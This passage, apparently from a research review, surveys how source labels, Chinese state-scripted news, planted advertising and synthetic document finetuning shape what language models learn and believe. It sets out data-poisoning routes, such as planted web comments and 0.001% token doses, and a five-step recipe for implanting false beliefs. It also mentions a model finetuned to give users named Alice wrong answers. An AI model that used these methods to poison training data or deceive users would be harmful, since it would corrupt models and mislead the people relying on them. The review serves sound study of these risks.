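Labels helped with longer openings, but only by a few points, and mainly when they left part of the grammar for the model to infer. Full labels never did clearly better than none. Labels hurt performance on short openings much more than they helped on longer ones, even though the unlabelled half of the training documents gave the model some practice at guessing.

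Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a similar pattern on real text. The model trained with web addresses had its one-point advantage when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, it scored 46.9%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. A longer prompt gives the model more evidence about what kind of text it is processing, although benchmark questions don't much resemble pages from a particular website.

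With enough text, labels may make a model better at recognizing writers. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists at the *Guardian* had written an article, using the model's activations at the 100th token. Probes were more accurate on models trained with web addresses than on the ordinary model, both at this task and at predicting a page's quality. This is consistent with the result on grammars, where labels did harm only when the opening was short.

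### Naming a source at test time

A model trained with addresses also responds to an address in its prompt. Gao and colleagues gave their 1.6-billion-parameter model common-sense questions without worked examples, and it answered 54.7% correctly. It answered 60.9% correctly when the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, preceded the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan. Inventing a suitable address for each of the ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com, raised the model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the average of the model trained without addresses barely changed. Wikipedia's address made the text from both models less toxic, especially the text from the model trained with addresses.

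The model has therefore learned that different sites go with different kinds of answers. It would need such knowledge to discount a poor source, but it could also use it merely to imitate that source. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi provide an extreme example of imitation. They exaggerated a label's influence by changing the score of each possible next token to

score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label),

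where γ = 1 gives the normal effect of the label. They asked a model to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under a label for fashion blogs. At γ = 2, the reason was his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4 he wore too much jewelry. The model presumably had not changed its mind about Caesar. A label for spam and advertisements similarly gave a text about Paris a promotional tone, so the model had learned what advertisements sound like.

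Castillo and colleagues used labels to control a model more securely. In an ordinary model, whoever writes the prompt can change the source the model infers, for instance by adding a few Reddit-style sentences. An advertiser who writes like an independent reviewer exploits the same weakness. Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the upcoming passage through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. The 844 possible descriptions cover content and style rather than the page's source. Mancelle-3B was easier to steer than comparable open models controlled through prompts or changes to their activations, and it resisted adversarial prompts better. Castillo and colleagues did not test whether it learned different facts from different sources.

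### Labels and factual answers

These studies measure efficiency, benchmark scores and control over a model's output. None of them trains one copy of a model on a claim under an advertiser's web address and another copy on the same claim under an independent laboratory's, then tests whether both copies treat the claim as true to the same degree.

The most relevant benchmark that Gao and colleagues used is TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions. If training with web addresses taught models to discount unreliable sites, their scores on it should rise. Scores rose by 2.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the training data, for models with 1.6 billion parameters. But at the other three sizes, models trained with addresses scored 0.2 to 1.7 points lower than ordinary ones.

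Any direct test of belief would also need a cooldown, a final stretch of training on documents without addresses. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of a missing address for disbelief. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with addresses to the end and tested it without them, its accuracy on common-sense questions was 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for ordinary training. Replacing the last tenth of training with plain documents raised it to 63.8%. Although those documents were new to the model, it had probably already learned much of what it needed but could not use it well without an address.

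In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closest to testing whether source labels affect the facts a model gives. They trained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. Their test questions have different answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes the census. For 1,700 pairs of countries and answers, they measured how often a model's preference switched to the right answer when the country in the prompt changed.

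Both kinds of model had the country in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of labels in training. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained without labels switched correctly for 6.0% of the pairs and the one trained with them for 7.8%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%, a difference of about 47 pairs. Labels helped far less than the increase in model size, but they can affect which fact a model selects, at least when the prompt names the country. However, both answers in a pair are true in their own country, so a model can switch correctly without trusting either source less.

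## Training on state propaganda

When a government orders newspapers to print an article, researchers know the article's purpose without inferring it from the style. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such articles from China and measured how its answers about the Chinese government changed. They also searched training data for this kind of text and looked for signs of its influence on commercial models.

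The orders come from the Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies, which send newspapers scripts to publish. Some of the same researchers had earlier traced 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 to such scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles without disclosing the state's role to readers.

### Continued pretraining on scripted news

Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had trained on very little Chinese text and probably on almost no Chinese state media. They gave separate copies *continued pretraining*, which is further next-token training of an existing model, on three kinds of Chinese text:

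- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random web pages of similar length from CulturaX, a public collection of training text, leaving out pages that shared much wording with state media

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then finetuned every version, along with the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions so that each could answer questions. Most of the instructions were in English.

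The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the answers from the original model and the model with extra training, and picked the one that reflected better on China. If the extra training had changed nothing, GPT-4o would have picked the trained model's answer about half the time.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 examples, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The table shows the answers to two questions after all 64,000 examples.

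| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Random web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and there are several parties |

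Single answers do not always follow the averages. On elections, random web pages led to a more flattering answer than unscripted news did.

Comparing answers in pairs counts a slight change of tone as much as a complete reversal. But scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o judged separately whether each answer reflected positively on China. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, gave similar results. Finetuning on Chinese translations of the instructions weakened the effect without removing it.

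The effect also depended on the language of the question. For the copy trained on scripted news, it was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers shifted less in English than in Chinese, and answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

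The model's answers shifted by different amounts in different languages, which fits two explanations. The model may have learned how people usually write about China in Chinese, and imitated them when asked questions in Chinese. Or the training may have changed what the model believed about China, but the change carried over imperfectly to other languages. Models also transfer ordinary facts between languages imperfectly, and do it better when the languages share vocabulary.

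### Whether the model discounted the scripts

The government would presumably have ordered articles calling China democratic whether or not that was true. A reader who knew this should learn almost nothing from them about whether China is democratic, as with the paid author in the earlier example. The model's answers changed a lot, so any discounting was too weak to cancel the articles' effect.

Waight and colleagues did not test whether the model could tell scripted articles from unscripted ones, either by asking it or by training a probe, so their results do not show whether it recognized the articles as propaganda. Models can identify a good deal of propaganda when asked, but this one may have missed the difference, or it may have represented the difference without using it in learning.

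The model could have discounted the scripted articles and still learned more from them if they were more favourable to the government. If 90% of scripted articles and 60% of unscripted ones praised the government, a model that gave scripted praise three quarters of the normal weight would still learn more praise from the scripted articles, because 0.9 × 0.75 is 0.675, which is more than 0.6. The larger effect of scripted news is therefore not evidence that the model gave it as much weight as other news.

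The matched articles could easily differ in this way. The researchers sorted articles into very broad topics, such as business and finance or local politics, and they note that two matched articles need not share a theme. A scripted article about a party congress could be matched with an unscripted report on a city's road budget. The congress article would probably change a model's answer about China's political system more, even if both journalists wrote sincerely.

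Scripted news may also be more repetitive. The researchers removed duplicate articles before training, but standard phrases would have remained, and newspapers following the same instructions would probably use similar wording. In experiments with contradictory biographies, Li and colleagues found that models prefer claims from sources that agree with the rest of the training data. Thousands of articles with one message agree with each other, so they could gain credibility this way without independent support.

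Style is a less likely explanation for the gap between scripted and unscripted articles, because both are written as news. It could help explain why news had more effect than random web pages. Li and colleagues also tested two Chinese models on Chinese text, and the models favored facts in newspaper style over facts in social media style 57.2% and 60.1% of the time.

Two features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary pretraining. The model trained on the Chinese articles last, and recent training text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The model had also seen little earlier Chinese text that could offset the articles' influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge the problem with training order and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

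To isolate the effect of intent, an experimenter would need to keep the claims, their number and how favourable they are the same, and change only the evidence of who ordered the text. One copy of the model could train on scripted articles and another on neutral rewrites of those articles. If the model discounts propaganda, training on the rewrites should change its answers more than training on the scripted articles.

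### Other comparisons of slanted sources

An experiment with two encyclopedias compared more closely matched sources. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) first had four open models debate political questions with simulated users. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase as a burden on workers, while a right-leaning user might oppose it as an overreach by the state.

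The researchers then finetuned models on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the AI company xAI's model. Finetuning could largely erase the preference for left-leaning users or reverse it, depending on the political slant of the training text. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects in the same genre, so neither topic nor format easily explains the result. But encyclopedia articles are presented as information, and the experiment did not test whether the models detected any intent to persuade.

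The origin of a model's training text is also a poor guide to its behaviour when many other factors vary. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users on Russian disinformation. The Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly, while the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted it least when the questions were in Russian. They conclude that the training text's composition, its languages and the prompt format matter more than the community a model is meant for. These were finished models with different histories, so the result does not conflict with the controlled experiment on scripted news, but it does show that inferring the effect of propaganda from a model's intended users is risky.

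### How common state media is in training data

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, for text that overlapped with state-coordinated media. The state-coordinated media included the scripted articles and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They compared documents by their five-word sequences and set a threshold for a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed signs of copying, and the other 95%.

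About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while the rate for football and the weather was close to the overall figure. The state therefore wrote an unusually large share of the training text about Chinese politics.

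Checking web addresses would miss most of this text, since only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had copied the wording or drawn on the same source. A model pretrained on documents with their web addresses could learn that a government site is unreliable about its own government and still have no sign that the same paragraph is unreliable when it appears on a blog.

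This also helps to explain a much lower estimate in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). They used web addresses to identify state media pages in FineWeb, another public collection, and found that these made up 0.2% of Chinese pages and 1.0% of Russian ones. The share was far higher in some languages with little other text online, at 7.8% in Belarusian, 8.3% in Turkmen and 17.8% in Uyghur. These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, which supplied about two fifths of the state media pages in Belarusian and Uyghur.

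State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013. Some of this change depends on how outlets are classified; with labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The share rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages for training, while controlled outlets mostly continued to allow them.

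### Signs of influence in commercial models

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the developers' models had memorized state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated text. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often. The opening words of the state phrases had more possible continuations on average, so these phrases were not simply easier to guess.

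The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that evaluators could not tell which language had produced them. Nine research assistants judged the answers from GPT-3.5, and on questions about China they chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%. A further audit used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges:

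| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The gap also appeared when the researchers used questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Within each company, the larger model had the wider gap between languages. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that models discount propaganda they recognize. Larger models are presumably better at recognizing propaganda, so discounting might narrow the gap, but they should also be better at learning what people write in each language, which would widen it.

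Differences between languages have other possible causes. Chinese writers with no connection to the state may think better of their government than English-speaking writers do of theirs, and censorship removes criticism from the Chinese web without adding propaganda. To see whether the pattern extended beyond China, the researchers compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English. This is a correlation, and because each of the six studies has other possible explanations, the researchers base their conclusion on all six together.

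These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues repeated the main ones on then-current models in 2026 for a companion website. All of the new models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones had, so they had evidently not learned to disregard this material.

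### Advertising and other persuasive text

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on advertisements, paid reviews or persuasive rewrites with a copy trained on neutral text making the same claims. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment on planting commercial preferences.

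The researchers wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. One answer praises Citroen's advanced suspension and plush interiors. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 of these passages into ordinary web text and pretrained small models on the mixture from scratch. They then measured, on 20 new passages, how often a model gave a higher probability to the version that praised the favoured company than to the same text with the names swapped.

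Models trained on no such passages preferred the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the passages added at each share of the training tokens. The last column is for models that the researchers later finetuned as assistants on clean data.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
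| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest dose had more effect on larger models, but those models also trained on more text, so they saw more copies at the same percentage. If each passage is about 50 tokens long, a share of 0.001% means roughly 13 copies of each passage for the smallest model and 260 for the largest, and a share of 0.1% means about 1,300 and 26,000. A reader who understood that one advertiser had written all the copies would learn nothing from the repetition, but the models' preferences generally grew with the number of copies, up to a shift of about 20 points.

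Finetuning removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the effect of scripted news survived finetuning in a model ten times the size. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Graf and colleagues spread their passages throughout pretraining, while Waight and colleagues put the scripted news at the end. Graf and colleagues also measured preference between two car brands in otherwise identical sentences, which is a much narrower measure than the tone of an answer about a government.

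The passages came in three formats: a chat between a user and an assistant, a question and answer marked Q and A, and plain text without labels. Before finetuning, all three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points. All the passages were one-sided, and the researchers did not train models on neutrally worded versions of the same claims. The experiment therefore shows that models can absorb one-sided praise, but not whether they would have absorbed more from a neutral source.

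Graf and colleagues also studied how such text could get into training data. Most banner advertisements never get in, because browsers load them after opening the page, and the standard collections of web text store the page before that happens. The advertising that models train on must therefore be in the page itself, for instance in product descriptions, sponsored articles or readers' comments.

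Posting comments on web pages is an easy way for outsiders to get text into training data. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying these shares gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. That chance is low for any single comment, but automated software can post many of them.

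Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claims they planted survived this step. Rewriting could make it harder for a model to discount such claims, since it may replace promotional language with neutral prose while keeping the claims.

### Planting propaganda and filtering it out

Some propagandists already seem to be writing for models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) summarizes investigations that found the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to attract human readers. Investigators call this tactic *LLM grooming*. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third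 of their responses. Chatbots can also pick up such stories from web pages they look up while answering, so this figure does not measure the effect of training.

Retrieved articles can have their own influence on a model's answers. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments usually aim at foreigners.

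A developer can try to remove propaganda before training instead of relying on the model to discount it. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages, and they knew of no earlier developer who had. They first blocked websites on lists of known propaganda and disinformation sources, including outlets under European Union sanctions. The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

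Blocking a list of websites removes only some propaganda, as the copies of Chinese state media on other sites suggest. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the documents that did, because such documents also appeared on mainstream sites. The best language model, which judged the content instead of the address, reached an F1 of 0.73. Smaller models flagged too many pages because they mistook discussion of a narrative for endorsement. Deleting whole subjects has a similar problem, since it removes honest reports on the war in Ukraine along with the propaganda about it.

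## Training on documents labelled false or made to look credible

The Chinese newspapers did not disclose which articles the state had ordered, so a model trained on them could infer this only from the text. An experimenter can instead state a document's purpose at the top, even when that purpose is to deceive the model. A team led by Stewart Slocum tested several such labels in *Believe It or Not*, and also tested whether a model learns less from a claim when no credible source seems to support it.

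### Synthetic document finetuning

The experiments use *synthetic document finetuning*, which tries to make a model believe a chosen claim by finetuning it on many model-written documents that all take the claim for granted. Safety researchers use it to build models with known false beliefs and study how they behave. One of the team's claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, and Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, gave the usual figure before training. The procedure has five steps:

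1. The researchers prepare a *universe context*, several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them.
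3. A language model criticizes and revises each document.
4. The researchers put a short, fixed tag at the start of each document and leave it out of the loss. They also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures make the trained model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. They finetune Llama, which is already an assistant, on 40,000 of the documents and 40,000 web pages, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model trains on some 20 million tokens about one claim.

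The team repeated this for 24 claims, which it sorted by how plausible they would seem to the model:

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
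| Events after it ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 |

The cake claim counts as egregious because it contradicts something the model knows well.

### How the team measured belief

A model that only repeats a claim has not internalized it, so the team looked for three kinds of evidence. One was whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. The team asked the model trained on the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the team left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

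The team also challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

Finally, the researchers trained linear probes to separate true from false statements on other subjects, then applied them to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the correct alternative as false.

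Most of the models passed most of these tests, except on egregious claims. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text containing it. The documents were all in English, yet the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But the model trained on scripted Chinese news changed its answers less in other languages.

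The *context comparison* is one of the harder measures. The model reads the full false account and the full true account, then reasons about which is more likely. In the tests of credibility and labels, this can reveal differences that simple questions miss.

### Who seems to be making the claim

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had shown that models can learn to discount a source, and Slocum's team wanted to know whether anything similar happened with its documents. Claude rewrote the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

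- with well-known people and institutions as the authorities
- with believable but invented authorities
- with no named authorities or other marks of credibility
- with everyday words in place of technical language

Using real authorities, invented ones or none made no difference to belief. Rewriting the text in everyday language weakened belief on some measures, particularly the context comparison. But the accounts in that comparison are highly technical, so they may simply have been less familiar to a model trained on everyday language. This rewrite also changed more of the text than the others did and often made it more generic.

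Other qualities of the documents affected belief much more. The team started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when Claude removed the contradictions or made the documents support the claim more directly. Making them more realistic raised belief much less.

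These results count against a strong effect of credibility, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. For the subtle claims and events before the model's knowledge cutoff, belief was already high after 10,000 documents. If Llama had learned only a quarter as much from each document without a credible source, 40,000 of them would have had about the same effect as 10,000 with one, and simple questions would have shown little difference. The context comparison is somewhat less prone to this problem because its scores kept rising with more documents.

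So many documents could convince even a suspicious Bayesian reader. Suppose each document is 0.1% more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, and the reader treats the documents as independent. After 40,000 documents, the reader's odds that the claim is true have grown by a factor of 1.001 to the power of 40,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Slocum's team also trained each model on only one version of the documents, with none in the finetuning data supporting the opposite claim. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 preferred claims in newspaper style to claims in the style of novels, but their training data included contradictory claims in the two styles. Slocum's team might have found a preference for real institutions if the training data had included claims from real institutions that contradicted claims from invented ones.

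### Warnings at the top of the document

It is reasonable to treat the documents as independent only if they come from different writers. If they are labelled as all planted by one party, they should count for no more than repeated advertisements from the paid author in the earlier example. If the claim is also labelled false, belief in it should fall. An explicit warning is therefore a clearer test of discounting than a missing institution.

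The team's mildest warning was one line at the top of every training document, describing the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A longer warning also summarized the false account and identified the untrue parts. A third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

All three warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the models a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning and identified the document as false. The warning came before the claim, so late placement does not explain the weak effect.

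A warning that slightly weakened learning from every document could explain why the models seemed to heed warnings only about egregious claims. The models need not have weighed the warnings against what they already knew. Belief in egregious claims was fragile to begin with, so anything that made training less effective would have shown up there first. When the team trained on 2,000 distinct documents, repeated to fill the same number of training steps, belief in one such claim, that programmers habitually mark code for reviewers to skip, fell from 80% to 50%. Belief in the more plausible claims was much less sensitive to the change.

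The warnings also differ from the random tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. Those tags became meaningful during training because they reliably predicted which definitions would fit the answers. The finetuning data that Slocum's team used contained nothing that would train a model to treat the labelled documents differently. To do so, the model would have had to apply its existing understanding of the warnings to how it learned from the documents, and it mostly did not.

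Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found something similar with code. Enkhbayar finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code mixed with a larger amount of clean code, then asked it for programs, such as database queries, that could contain the same weaknesses.

| Added training text | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
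| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Fiction and news that mention hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The difference between code with and without warnings was not statistically significant. However, every percentage in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. With so few answers, even a real reduction of 20 percentage points could have failed to reach significance.

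Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context but not why it appeared there. The evidence that they don't learn why is weaker than it looks, because every answer from the model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning. The model had correctly learned that this kind of code comes with "DO NOT USE" above it, but not that it should write something else. Enkhbayar also found that the same internal features became active whether or not the insecure code had a warning. But both cases involved the same kind of code, so shared features do not rule out a separate representation of its purpose.

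### Recognizing a planted document

A document can look artificial even without a label. Slocum's team asked the original Llama model to rate how synthetic samples of 40 training documents looked. For most claims, it rated the samples as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. The model still learned the claims when it was trained on the documents.

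Large sets of model-written documents can show obvious signs of a common origin. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their work at the safety organization Apollo Research. They now give the writing model random names and a list of things to avoid.

After finetuning, the models in *Believe It or Not* rated documents supporting their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The models had learned the claims from the documents, so agreement between the two was not independent evidence that the documents were authentic, as it could have been if the models had learned the claims elsewhere.

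The team also tested whether knowing about the technique would make a model more resistant to it. They removed references to the experiment's claims from an Anthropic blog post about synthetic document finetuning, trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of the post, and then implanted the false claims as usual. In another version, they put the post in the prompt of a model that had already learned the claims. Neither approach made the model believe the claims any less.

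That result is less surprising than the failure of the warnings. The blog post describes a method, not the particular documents that use it, so to benefit from the post in training, the model would have to recall the method, recognize that the documents use it, and then learn less from them. Language models often fail to combine facts from separate training documents. GPT-4o, for example, failed to do so for two of the three chatbots that Imran and colleagues invented.

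### An instruction to pretend

One kind of label did stop the models from learning the claims. For this test, the researchers replaced the documents with synthetic chats between a user and an assistant. Each chat began with a system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's message) that gave the whole false account, identified it as false, and told the assistant to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies then treated the claim as fact. When the researchers tested the trained model without this prompt, it did not believe the claim, whichever group the claim belonged to.

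The table compares this condition with the others.

| Format | Label | Contents of the false account in the label? | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One-line warning | No | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Documents | Detailed warning | Summary | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Documents | Instruction to pretend | Summary | None left for egregious claims; lower for others on the context comparison |
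| Chats | Warning in the user's message or the reply | No | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Chats | Instruction to pretend, in the system prompt | Yes | No belief for any group |

Slocum's team suggests that the instruction activates a role-playing persona, different from the model's usual truthful one, and that training changes this persona instead. On this account, the model learns how to behave when pretending that cakes bake at 450°F, but its beliefs outside the role-play stay the same. A warning labels the document as false without activating another persona, so training still changes the usual one.

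The chat format alone cannot explain the result. Unlabelled chats implanted claims about as well as documents did when the loss covered both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Training on the replies alone produced weaker beliefs. When a chat contained a warning but no instruction to pretend, the model still learned the plausible claims.

The instruction's effect seems to depend on format, since the same idea worked only partly in documents. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models are less critical of documents than of chats. It could also be that an encyclopedia article, unlike a chat, has no assistant character to follow an instruction to pretend.

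### Did a persona absorb the training?

The successful condition combined a chat, a full statement of the false account and an instruction to pretend. A simpler explanation is that the statement alone produced the result. If the system prompt contains "450°F", the model can copy the number when the conversation turns to oven temperature. Training changes the weights less for tokens the model already predicts well, so it is unlikely to store an answer that is always in the prompt. The model then stops giving that answer when the prompt is removed.

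Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, provide evidence that this can happen without any pretence. They wanted a single model that would believe any false fact a user put in a special part of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, and put a statement of the relevant fact before each document. The statement had no label marking it as false and no instruction to play a role.

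The training generalized to facts the model had never seen. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of cases. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning, and the model gave them up more readily when a user pushed back.

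Sutradhar and Roger tried three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. When the fact was in the prompt, all three led to the same level of belief. When it wasn't, belief rose at the two higher rates but stayed at the original model's level at the lowest. So a model can train on documents that assert a false fact and end up no more inclined to believe it when the fact isn't in the prompt, even though nobody has told it to pretend.

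This weakens the case for a persona but does not settle the question. Sutradhar and Roger used about 500 documents per fact in their main training run, while Slocum's team found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The detailed warning in *Believe It or Not* is also evidence in the other direction, because it summarized the false account at the top of each document and the model still learned the plausible claims. But the summary may have left out too many details for the model to copy, and a higher learning rate could have the same effect as in Sutradhar and Roger's test.

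The model might also have learned a simple trigger. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model finetuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model may just have learned a response to the name, and probably wasn't trying to mislead Alice. Similarly, a model could learn to answer "450°F" after a certain system prompt without adopting a character. Smith and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether a model is playing a role or the context has changed its beliefs, since both can produce the same answers.

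What models learn from synthetic documents depends partly on context. Højmark and Scheurer found that the most effective way to make a model use an implanted fact in a test was to put the test's own prompt before the training documents, although this failed with some models. They also removed the fixed tag from the start of each document, because a model trained with it was less likely to mention the fact when the tag was absent. But a tag does not confine the belief to contexts where the tag appears. Slocum's team used one in its standard recipe, and its models still answered according to the false claims without it. If the instruction to pretend was only a trigger, it was much more effective than the tag.

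### Evidence from other kinds of role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured directly whether a character's beliefs become the model's own. They used 15 historical characters: ten real people, such as Darwin and Aristotle, and five generic types. For each, they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions answered in character. They then applied truth probes to false statements the character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

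Finetuning raised the score for these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The models adopted the characters' identities 98% of the time, so a failure to play the characters does not explain the small change. When a user challenged a statement the models had made in character, they defended it only 14% of the time.

This result fits the persona explanation and comes from the same model that Slocum's team used, but 300 varied examples are far fewer than 40,000 documents about one claim. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more intensive method, training the model to prefer in-character answers to its own and to describe itself as the character. This raised the probe scores by 0.12, and the models defended their statements 62% of the time. A persona may therefore keep a false belief separate only while the training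 is fairly light. The researchers kept the character's prompt in place during the tests, so the results do not show how much of the belief would remain without it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a more general account of when training under one prompt affects answers under others. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences all the characters it plays. Training under a prompt that produces a character close to the default changes the default, so the new behaviour spreads. If the prompt produces a very different character, the behaviour stays with that character.

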